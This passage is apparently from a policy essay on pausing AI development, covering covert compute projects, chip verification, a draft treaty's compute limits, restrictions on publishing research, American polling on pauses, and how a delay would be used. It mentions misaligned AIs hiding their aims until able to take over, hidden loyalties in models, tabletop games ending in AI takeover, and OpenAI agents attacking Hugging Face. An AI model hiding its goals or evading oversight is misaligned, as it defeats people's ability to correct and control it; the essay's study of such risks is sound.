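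Research in a covert project would be slow because it takes many experiments, and a covert project could run comparatively few. In the scenario, about half the world's chips do AI research before the deal. A project with 1.5% of all chips would have about a thirty-third of that number. The estimate behind Davidson's objection to Plan A is that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a thirty-third of the computing power would make it about 12 times slower, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take 12 years. With 500,000 chips out of 200 million, it would take about 40 years. This rough check gives an answer close to Plan A's.

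A long covert project would also wear out or outgrow its equipment. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years, so the project would need new ones from factories that inspectors were watching. Its staff would also have to keep the secret for a decade, though some might be afraid of what they were building.

The reassuring estimate depends on when the pause begins. If AI has already taken over most AI research by then, a covert project can start with copies of the best AI researchers, so its first years of work are already done. The estimate also depends on whether research needs so many chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader feared an algorithm efficient enough to need only modest hardware, and the reply was that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If that is right, a small hidden stock of chips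 would become dangerous only slowly, but counting chips gives little protection if such an algorithm is possible.

The danger of a covert project limits how long a pause can safely last. Astral Codex Ten gives it as one reason for Plan A to finish its work within a decade or so. Plan S aims for more than 25 years, which gives a covert project more time. A pause also makes success more valuable to such a project, as it does to one with a military exemption, because everyone else has stopped. A covert project that succeeded during a pause would be a direct route to monopolised control.

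### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector inside a registered data centre still has to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use. The most useful clue is the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. With 2025 methods, chips linked by slow cables could have been used to answer users' questions but not to train a large model. Inspectors can also measure electricity and heat, install cameras, and ask the operator to rerun a declared job to check whether the result matches.

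*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a design that combines several of these methods. Taps on the network cables would collect evidence of what the chips are doing, and very simple devices would make a digital fingerprint of the evidence so that any later change could be detected. Separate computers with no outside connection would then evaluate the evidence, for instance by repeating the calculation. The design does not need any chip that both sides trust, and users' confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The system would work with existing chips and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had wired it incorrectly.

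The parts of a verification system exist, but there is no complete system that the United States and China would both trust. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology is one to two years away. Controls built into chips could allow remote inspection but would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for good versions, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. Until such tools are ready, their proposed treaty would rely on inspectors stationed on site and require owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. A pause that began in 2027 might therefore shut down many chips that could safely have served customers.

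Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks workable methods exist for some agreements. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons, where governments would resist inspection. Research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to military secrets.

Enforcing a slowdown requires more detailed reporting than enforcing a halt, because inspectors have to know how much research a company is doing as well as whether it is training a large model. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit milder than switching off the chips depends on these audited reports. Even a company under a waiting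 period could break the rule by using chips that nobody was monitoring.

The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company record the chip-hours for every job, along with details such as the user, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company whose research is capped at 15% might really be using 21%, though the cap would still cut research a great deal. The same error would be more serious under a complete ban on research, because a company with a million chips could have 60,000 doing forbidden work.

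The hardest thing to check is whether people are using a finished model for AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this use to matter much. That is no longer a safe assumption, given how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress. The paper warns that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then need to know something about what people ask the models. That knowledge would give inspectors the political power that critics of Plan A fear.

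### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft sets its limits in training compute.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

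A technical body could allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing. People could keep using existing models if inspectors could verify that use.

The treaty's limits are lower than the amount of computation developers have already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better training methods. But like any freeze on training, the treaty would protect companies that already owned larger models. To reduce those companies' power, it would need a separate rule on sharing access to their models.

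A ban on training would have to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did. Treaty members would therefore supply no AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty unless the technical body made an exception.

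Each government would set its own penalties, severe enough to deter people from doing forbidden research. A footnote suggests that countries could treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The treaty bases these actions on the right of self-defence and says they may have to be pre-emptive.

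That is a clearer procedure than Plan A offers, but it has the same weakness as the inspections. The Council decides by consensus, so if the United States or China cheated, it could apparently veto the finding against it. The other country would then have to act alone.

Scher and colleagues admit that under a ban the world would do without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that governments could abuse their new powers, but think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting even if the chance of human extinction is as low as 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% might reasonably disagree, since many of the drawbacks would be certain.

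### How a fixed limit loses its force

A limit of 10^24 operations would not hold capability still, because training methods keep improving. The best available estimate is from 2024. Scher and colleagues use it to argue that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a run of 10^24 operations would therefore match a run of

10^24 × 3^*t*

operations today. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 3^5 = 243-fold.

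The estimate covers a period when people did nearly all the research, so progress may now be faster. A pause that successfully restricted research would slow it. The last column of the table shows how long it would take before a legal training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train.

| Progress in training methods | Fall in compute needed over five years | Time until a legal run could match gpt-oss-120B |
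|---|---|---|
| Half the estimated speed | 16-fold | 2.9 years |
| Estimated speed | 243-fold | 1.5 years |
| Twice the estimated speed | 59,000-fold | 9 months |

Small clusters would become a problem too. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside a declared site, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After five years of progress at the estimated speed, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in three days. To keep the original level of protection, the treaty's officials would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of one chip. Computing power also gets about 30% cheaper each year, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If both trends continued, hardware that could match the results of $500,000 of chips in 2025 would cost about $350 in 2030.

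The draft treaty allows officials to lower its limits quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do so at once, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. But if officials kept lowering the limits, they would before long have to monitor ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a few scattered academic computers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

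Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that might not give officials time to adjust the limits, as a gradual decline would.

On the other hand, the threefold trend comes from a period when researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. A ban on large runs would prevent many of those experiments. If 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, and a pause stopped all of that progress, the compute needed would fall only about 1.7-fold in five years. A fixed limit could then last for decades. Nobody has tested this, since no government has ever held AI computing constant.

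### Restricting research and publication

The draft treaty does not rely on such a slowdown and would restrict research into how to train general AI better, how to train AI across scattered computers, and how to design or make better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

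Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Officials would interview these researchers, track their employment and place auditors in organisations working on subjects close to the banned ones. A large secret team would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

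The United States has restricted scientific knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even by someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same constitutional question. It would also affect many more people, because companies and universities around the world already know how to train AI.

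The case for restricting publication is that researchers build on ideas that others publish. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the reader who worried about efficient algorithms gave the example of Google, which made OpenAI's and Anthropic's success possible by publishing the transformer. He would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, and would have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories.

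One of Plan A's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims, though he was open to it if there were the political will. Another participant asked what would happen if the cleared researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could use it in secret. The reader answered that this would still be better than telling everyone, because it would gain some time. But it would also give the method to the two governments best able to run a covert project, while keeping it from anyone who might expose them.

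Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes the opposite, that companies should publish more. Outside experts could then forecast progress better, which would improve government policy and help the wider scientific community work on alignment and security. Publishing such research used to be normal. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect what a model can do.

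During a pause, the same details would help anyone running a covert project. A compromise would be to publish test results and audited accounts of how companies use their chips, but keep new training methods secret. The public could then see roughly how capable the models were and whether companies were obeying the limits. But it would have to rely on the few people with clearances to find a secret loyalty or another flaw that came from how a developer trained its model.

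## What surveys show about public support for delay

Voters would have to tolerate a multi-year pause through several elections. In American surveys, support for a pause depends heavily on what exactly pollsters ask. About two-thirds of adults think AI is developing too fast, and in 2025 a similar share backed an immediate pause. But in 2026, when a pollster offered mandatory safety standards as the alternative, only about a fifth of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

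### Four attitudes that headlines merge

People who think AI is moving too fast may not want the government to act. Those who want rules may be happy for companies to keep developing AI under them. Others want developers to stop until they have shown that their systems are safe, and some want nobody ever to build the most powerful systems.

In three polls, most Americans said AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were unsure. The share was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% in a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation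 NORC, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing.

The February and September figures are close, which is a little surprising because, between the two surveys, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the heads of leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown. The surveys had different designs, which could hide a small shift, but there is no sign of a large one.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 51% of adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is not necessarily a complaint about the pace, because somebody who expected slow progress might be delighted to be wrong.

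Support for more regulation is just as broad. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people. Given the choice of too little, too much or about the right amount, 65% of 1,330 adults said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% of 1,320 said so in June and July, a rise small enough to be chance. Neither survey asked about delay. In August, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). A person could give all of these answers and still want companies to keep building more capable AI.

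The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults with direct questions about delay. It ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights the 64% who thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or never build it. The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who wanted a delay. For expert-level AI, described in the survey as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, 40% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety and 17% said never.

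People who want a permanent ban would presumably accept a pause as second best, so 64% is a fair measure of how many wanted developers to stop for now. It doesn't show how many supported a pause that ends, because almost half of that 64% did not want development to resume even if somebody proved it safe.

The main finding of CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is less than a pause.

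### A pause against different alternatives

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy, which the survey called a ban, was a pause on building systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being", until further research proved that they would be safe.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and results. Respondents preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. The description of the ban hardly changed between questions, so almost all of the 42-point fall in its support must come from the change in the alternative offered.

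The AI Policy Institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right. Support for a ban on local data centres followed the same pattern in the survey, at 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

The wording of the comparison between standards and a ban favoured standards, though. Voters read that companies would have to build in guardrails that prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes such guardrails would work has little reason to want a ban, but many supporters of a pause want one because they think nobody knows how to build them for much more capable systems. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation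 "with the counterargument attached", but these three questions included no objection to any option. The result shows that voters prefer effective safeguards to a halt, but they might answer differently about safeguards that could fail.

A Public First poll for Politico, conducted online from 13 to 15 September among 2,064 adults, offered a different choice. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Support for the pause was 58% among Kamala Harris voters and 44% among Donald Trump voters. The first option combined two opinions, so it was awkward for people who want much better AI but think developers should stop until it is safe.

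The table shows these results alongside an older one from 2023 and the 64% who supported an "immediate pause" in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

| Survey | What people could choose instead of a pause | Support for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Opposing it or staying neutral | 51% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Opposing it or staying neutral | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation of AI developers | 63% |
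| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continued development for its benefits | 48% |

A campaigner for a pause could truthfully quote 64% and an opponent 21%. The lower figure is probably more useful for predicting what a legislature would do, because a pause would have to compete there with bills that require testing and audits.

### Wording and the habit of agreeing

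Soon after the 2023 open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on the wording, and 19 to 23% opposed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutral question. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and briefly explained why others disagreed. It found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

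The fall of seven to ten points is consistent with people favouring whatever a question makes sound respectable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because Rethink Priorities also recruited different people from a different website. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The safest conclusion is that more Americans supported a pause than opposed it under every wording, and that the size of the majority depended partly on the pollster.

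The gap was much larger on the broader question of whether AI will do more good than harm. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good, while Monmouth University had found only 9% a couple of months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. It also offered fewer answers, so some people who leaned slightly towards "good" may have chosen "equal".

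Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of the voters it polled agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Two other statements, about an off switch and the risk of losing control, drew 86% and 84% agreement. When the institute asked voters to choose between two policies, no majority was that large. Agreeing with any of the three statements meant favouring caution, so acquiescence would inflate all three figures. The institute could have measured the effect by giving half the voters a reversed statement, such as that companies should be free to build such systems before they can demonstrate control.

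Acquiescence may also have affected the Future of Life Institute's survey, which let people support several approaches at once. In that survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. They may have thought that either would be better than the present situation. That explanation is less plausible for respondents who worked in AI. Heavy regulation was their most popular approach, yet 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few supported both.

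Details can also change opinions. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), people were sceptical about AI in war when the question was abstract, but more approved than disapproved when the pollster described the American military using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. The description also emphasised the speed of this work. A pause is still abstract for most people, and support might rise or fall if a question described inspectors in data centres or a medicine that arrived three years late.

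### Weak opinions and low priority

Rethink Priorities warned that its questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. One way to check is to ask the same people again, as Annenberg did with 1,241 people about four months apart. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the United States and 0.66 for how often people used AI, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 that it was no guide. People's general view of AI was therefore about as stable as their account of their own habits, which suggests that most of them were not guessing. Annenberg does not report a correlation for regulation, and nobody has published one for a pause.

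People seem to have weaker opinions about specific arrangements than about AI regulation in general. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, 1% were unsure, but 33% were unsure when it asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. A pause would raise many questions about specific arrangements.

Few voters treat AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still ranked two other issues higher. Perhaps they thought nothing could be done, or gave the pollster a more dramatic answer than they believed. Either way, a politician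 who ignored their view on AI at the time would have been unlikely to lose many of their votes over it.

This may be changing, because that survey came before the July attack. Local data centres have already become a political issue. Annenberg found that opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, while opinion on regulation barely moved. But 72% of opponents in Quinnipiac's survey gave electricity costs as a reason, and they may not care whether a company trains a better model somewhere else.

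### Whom the pollsters reached

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list or panel that covers nearly the whole population. The AP-NORC and Annenberg surveys used panels recruited this way, and Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from commercial web panels, then weighted the results to match the electorate by gender, race, education, age and past vote. Weighting corrects imbalances in those characteristics, but not any difference in attitudes between people who join web panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

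The institute points out that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both surveys could share a bias.

A poll on a news site or in a newsletter, where any reader can vote, is far less reliable. Suppose 30% of readers want a pause, and 5% of them vote, but only 1% of the other readers do. The poll would then report 68% support for a pause. Having more readers would not reduce the error, because it comes from who chooses to vote.

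The three probability surveys asked about speed and regulation, while the table's figures on support for a pause come largely from online samples. The evidence that Americans are uneasy about AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular level of support for stopping it.

There is little evidence from other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern in Britain, but worry is even weaker evidence of support for a pause than the view that AI is moving "too fast". A lasting pause would need China's participation, and all the surveys that asked about delay were American.

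### Support for delay and support for a plan

The 2023 questions were about the open letter's six-month pause, but none of the pause questions from 2025 and 2026 gives a length. Someone who supports a pause "for the time being" or "until proven safe" could have six months or 25 years in mind. "Until proven safe" also leaves open who would judge the proof. A person who would trust the companies' own tests and a person who would demand agreement among the world's scientists might give the same answer while wanting pauses of very different lengths.

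In the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how developers build advanced AI, with national regulators close behind and technology companies fourth. But Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it. People who want a pause may be picturing a neutral scientific body in charge, but a government department or a committee of American and Chinese officials would probably run it.

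Voters are also divided over working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The AI Policy Institute found more support for cooperation in June, when 55% supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them. The question included the objection that adversaries like China might continue without restrictions. But safety standards shared mainly with allies would require much less of the United States than a joint halt with China.

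A few surveys mention a drawback of delay. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% preferred speed, even if that led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions made delay sound sensible, because anyone who rejected it had to accept mistakes or turn down a careful approach.

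Neither question included an estimate of how much respondents would lose from a delay. This matters because many people expect AI to benefit medicine, and a voter might accept waiting one year for a new cancer drug but not ten. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research, and 83% of Bryson Gillette's respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

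Proof of safety is the only change after a pause that the survey questions cover. They don't mention who would control AI when development resumed, although people do care about this. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. The figure was 75% among respondents who knew most about current AI and 48% among those who knew least. But nobody asked them whether a pause should let weaker companies catch up, or whether a company should be able to keep using a powerful model it had not released.

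Some measures that would spread control might be unpopular. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they preferred keeping powerful AI from America's enemies while maintaining America's strategic advantage, or giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters chose the first by 71% to 17%. Plan A, the proposal that goes furthest in using delay to let rivals catch up, would have American companies publish their training methods where Chinese companies could use them. Many voters who want delay would probably object to that.

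A more useful survey would describe a specific plan. It could ask people to suppose that the United States and China both stopped training more capable models, that inspectors from each country could enter the other's data centres, and that companies kept selling their existing models. Pollsters could then randomly assign each respondent a pause of one, three or ten years, and say that it would delay new medicines by about as long. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has shown that people can weigh such trade-offs. In its 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

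The existing surveys weaken the objection that the American public would never accept a pause. A president who proposed one would probably start with more supporters than opponents, including many of Trump's voters. But public support doesn't show that a pause would work. Even if 90% of Americans wanted one, Chinese officials would have no more reason to comply, and hidden chips would be no easier to find. The surveys also don't show how long support would last. Respondents were judging a pause that had not yet deprived anyone of a job or a treatment, but by its third year voters would know what they were giving up.

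## What would be different after the delay

By the third year of a pause, voters would want to know what they had gained. Suppose every developer stops training advanced AI in 2027 and starts again in 2030. If nobody has learned how to make AI safer, passed a law or caught up with the leading company in that time, whatever would have gone wrong in 2028 could still go wrong in 2031. Anyone arguing for a delay therefore has to say what will change, who will change it and how people will be able to tell whether it has changed.

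A delay would give governments time to work on policy, but they might not use it. According to Axios' summary, governments' need for that time is part of the AI Futures Project's case for slowing down.

Waiting also has downsides. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, estimates how much a year's delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay has to cut the risk from misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

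His estimate leaves out monopolised control, and he calls it "quite unobvious" how some kinds of restraint would affect concentrated power. A year of delay that cut the chance of an AI takeover by five points but raised the chance of an equally lasting dictatorship by six would do more harm than good.

### Safer methods

Advocates of a delay mention better safety research more often than any other change. Company researchers would do most of this work, with help from academics and eventually from AI. Nobody knows how much a month of it would improve safety, so nobody knows how long the delay has to be.

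*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem with figures based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months. A rival close behind allows at most another 12 months of delay, so a company has at most 30 months in total. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rules permit, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole job just over 17. If the research were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months and miss the 30-month limit.

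Gan also describes how a company could use the delay to reduce risk. Computing power in the model quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety. A company that did safety research first and then followed the old schedule would face an 8% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, even if the research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. These figures cover only loss of control to AI, not the chance that somebody uses a safe AI to take power.

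Researchers disagree about whether this work needs more capable models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, working at 100 times human speed, might finish in a few years. A clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply wait for each fault to appear and then fix it. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, from the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argues that alignment work based mainly on theory had done very little, at best, to show how to align powerful AI.

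Belrose's objection was stronger when there were no powerful models to study. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" from the best models. A pause that let them keep experimenting on the much better models of 2026 would avoid most of the problem Belrose described. But Karnofsky also warned that even decades might not be long enough, since security could take years to build and nobody could predict when breakthroughs in alignment would come.

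Waiting for human-level AI to help has its own risks. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty behind Plan S, point out that the first such systems might not solve the problem quickly and might not be under control. More capable systems would be better researchers but more dangerous. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that a later pause would also be harder to bring about.

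A pause can also prevent the research it is supposed to make time for. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games, in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo described a game in which governments kept cutting the computing power available for AI development without finding out what companies used it for. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs did no safety research. After a couple of years, the players knew little more than when they started. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. He recalled something like this happening roughly twice.

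Successful safety research wouldn't prevent monopolised control, and an AI that reliably obeys its owner might make it easier. In another game, developers had aligned their AIs, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The most useful safety research for preventing that outcome is research on detecting loyalties that somebody has hidden in a model.

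### Laws, access and public understanding

Legislators can write laws that limit companies and governments without better AI, and these laws are directly relevant to monopolised control. Scher and colleagues think world leaders would want "at least years" to deal with concentrated power, unemployment and other problems. They don't say which institutions would limit concentrated power, or who would set them up.

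Some delay would certainly help regulators recruit. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a critic imagined an American AI agency with only 200 staff, because an organisation can't easily more than double in a year. Doubling every year for three years would take it to 1,600. But in the critic's story, a quarter of the staff joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. While the agency deals with this and many other complaints, an Indian company finds a training method that makes its model cleverer, and rivals copy it before the agency makes any progress. More staff would not make the agency's leaders better at noticing which complaint mattered.

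New laws can also strengthen the wrong people. Krier argues that the state has been responsible for more of history's horrors than commerce has. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already take over an AI company through the Defense Production Act, or destroy its revenue with export controls. If so, legislators worried about state power should start by limiting those powers. A pause that created a new regulator and left them alone would give the president another way to control AI companies.

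Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators, because an agency can approve AI systems without owning any, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Separating approval from ownership is harder internationally, because there is no neutral body that both Washington and Beijing would trust with their secrets.

Wider access to AI doesn't require models beyond the existing frontier, but it does depend on followers catching up and on regulators holding the leader back or making it share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a joint pause during which computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After everyone had obeyed the pause for 24 months, it would need less than six. This makes control by a single company or state less likely, because a leader that abused its position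 could soon face an equal. But a follower that cheated could catch up just as fast, so inspectors would have half as long to detect the cheating.

Better public understanding would come from companies, journalists and AI itself. Noahpinion recommends fuller publication, which would help. Astral Codex Ten describes a bolder hope that AI forecasters will advise voters, politicians and the media well enough to revive a rigid political system. Nobody gives a date for this, and it probably needs better models than today's. Kokotajlo notes that social progress will lag behind AI in any case, because people still think at human speed.

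A participant in the discussion of the scenario doubted that more information would persuade anyone. He wrote that people who have considered the danger and still dismiss it have failed to learn from the evidence already available. The 2026 surveys slightly support his view, since American opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed after the attack on Hugging Face.

Better public understanding helps prevent monopolised control mainly while a coup still needs human helpers, who can refuse to take part if they recognise a power grab. But if millions of people relied on one AI adviser, whoever secretly controlled it could powerfully influence them, so better understanding only helps if there are several independent advisers.

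### Ten years, several decades or a few weeks

Plan A has the most detailed timetable for using the delay.

| Date in the scenario | What developers may do | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stop for about six months | Setting up verification |
| Early 2030s | Train better models below a ceiling that the United States and China raise together | Letting companies catch up and governments try out rules |
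| Mid-2030s | Stay at the level of top human experts | Using those AIs, under guard, for safety research |
| About 2040 | Start building superintelligence, if the AIs judge it safe | Giving aligned AI the final say over powers such as nuclear weapons |

During the long hold in the 2030s, the AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them. The hold would have no fixed end. Kokotajlo would let it continue until alignment was solved, and Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs asked for that long.

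Plan A aims for about a decade partly because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the American-Russian arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project thinks ten years would let developers and governments learn by trial and error in public view, while its other plans allow a few months at most. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

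In the last step, an aligned AI would take control of the nuclear missiles, while people would still run day-to-day policy. This could either prevent monopolised control or make it permanent. If the AI is independent, it would be a strong check on insiders, because it would refuse to launch the missiles for a president attempting a coup. But if somebody has hidden a loyalty in it, that person would control the missiles, and nobody else could take them back. So before the handover, outsiders would need good evidence that the AI doesn't secretly favour anyone, as well as evidence that it is safe.

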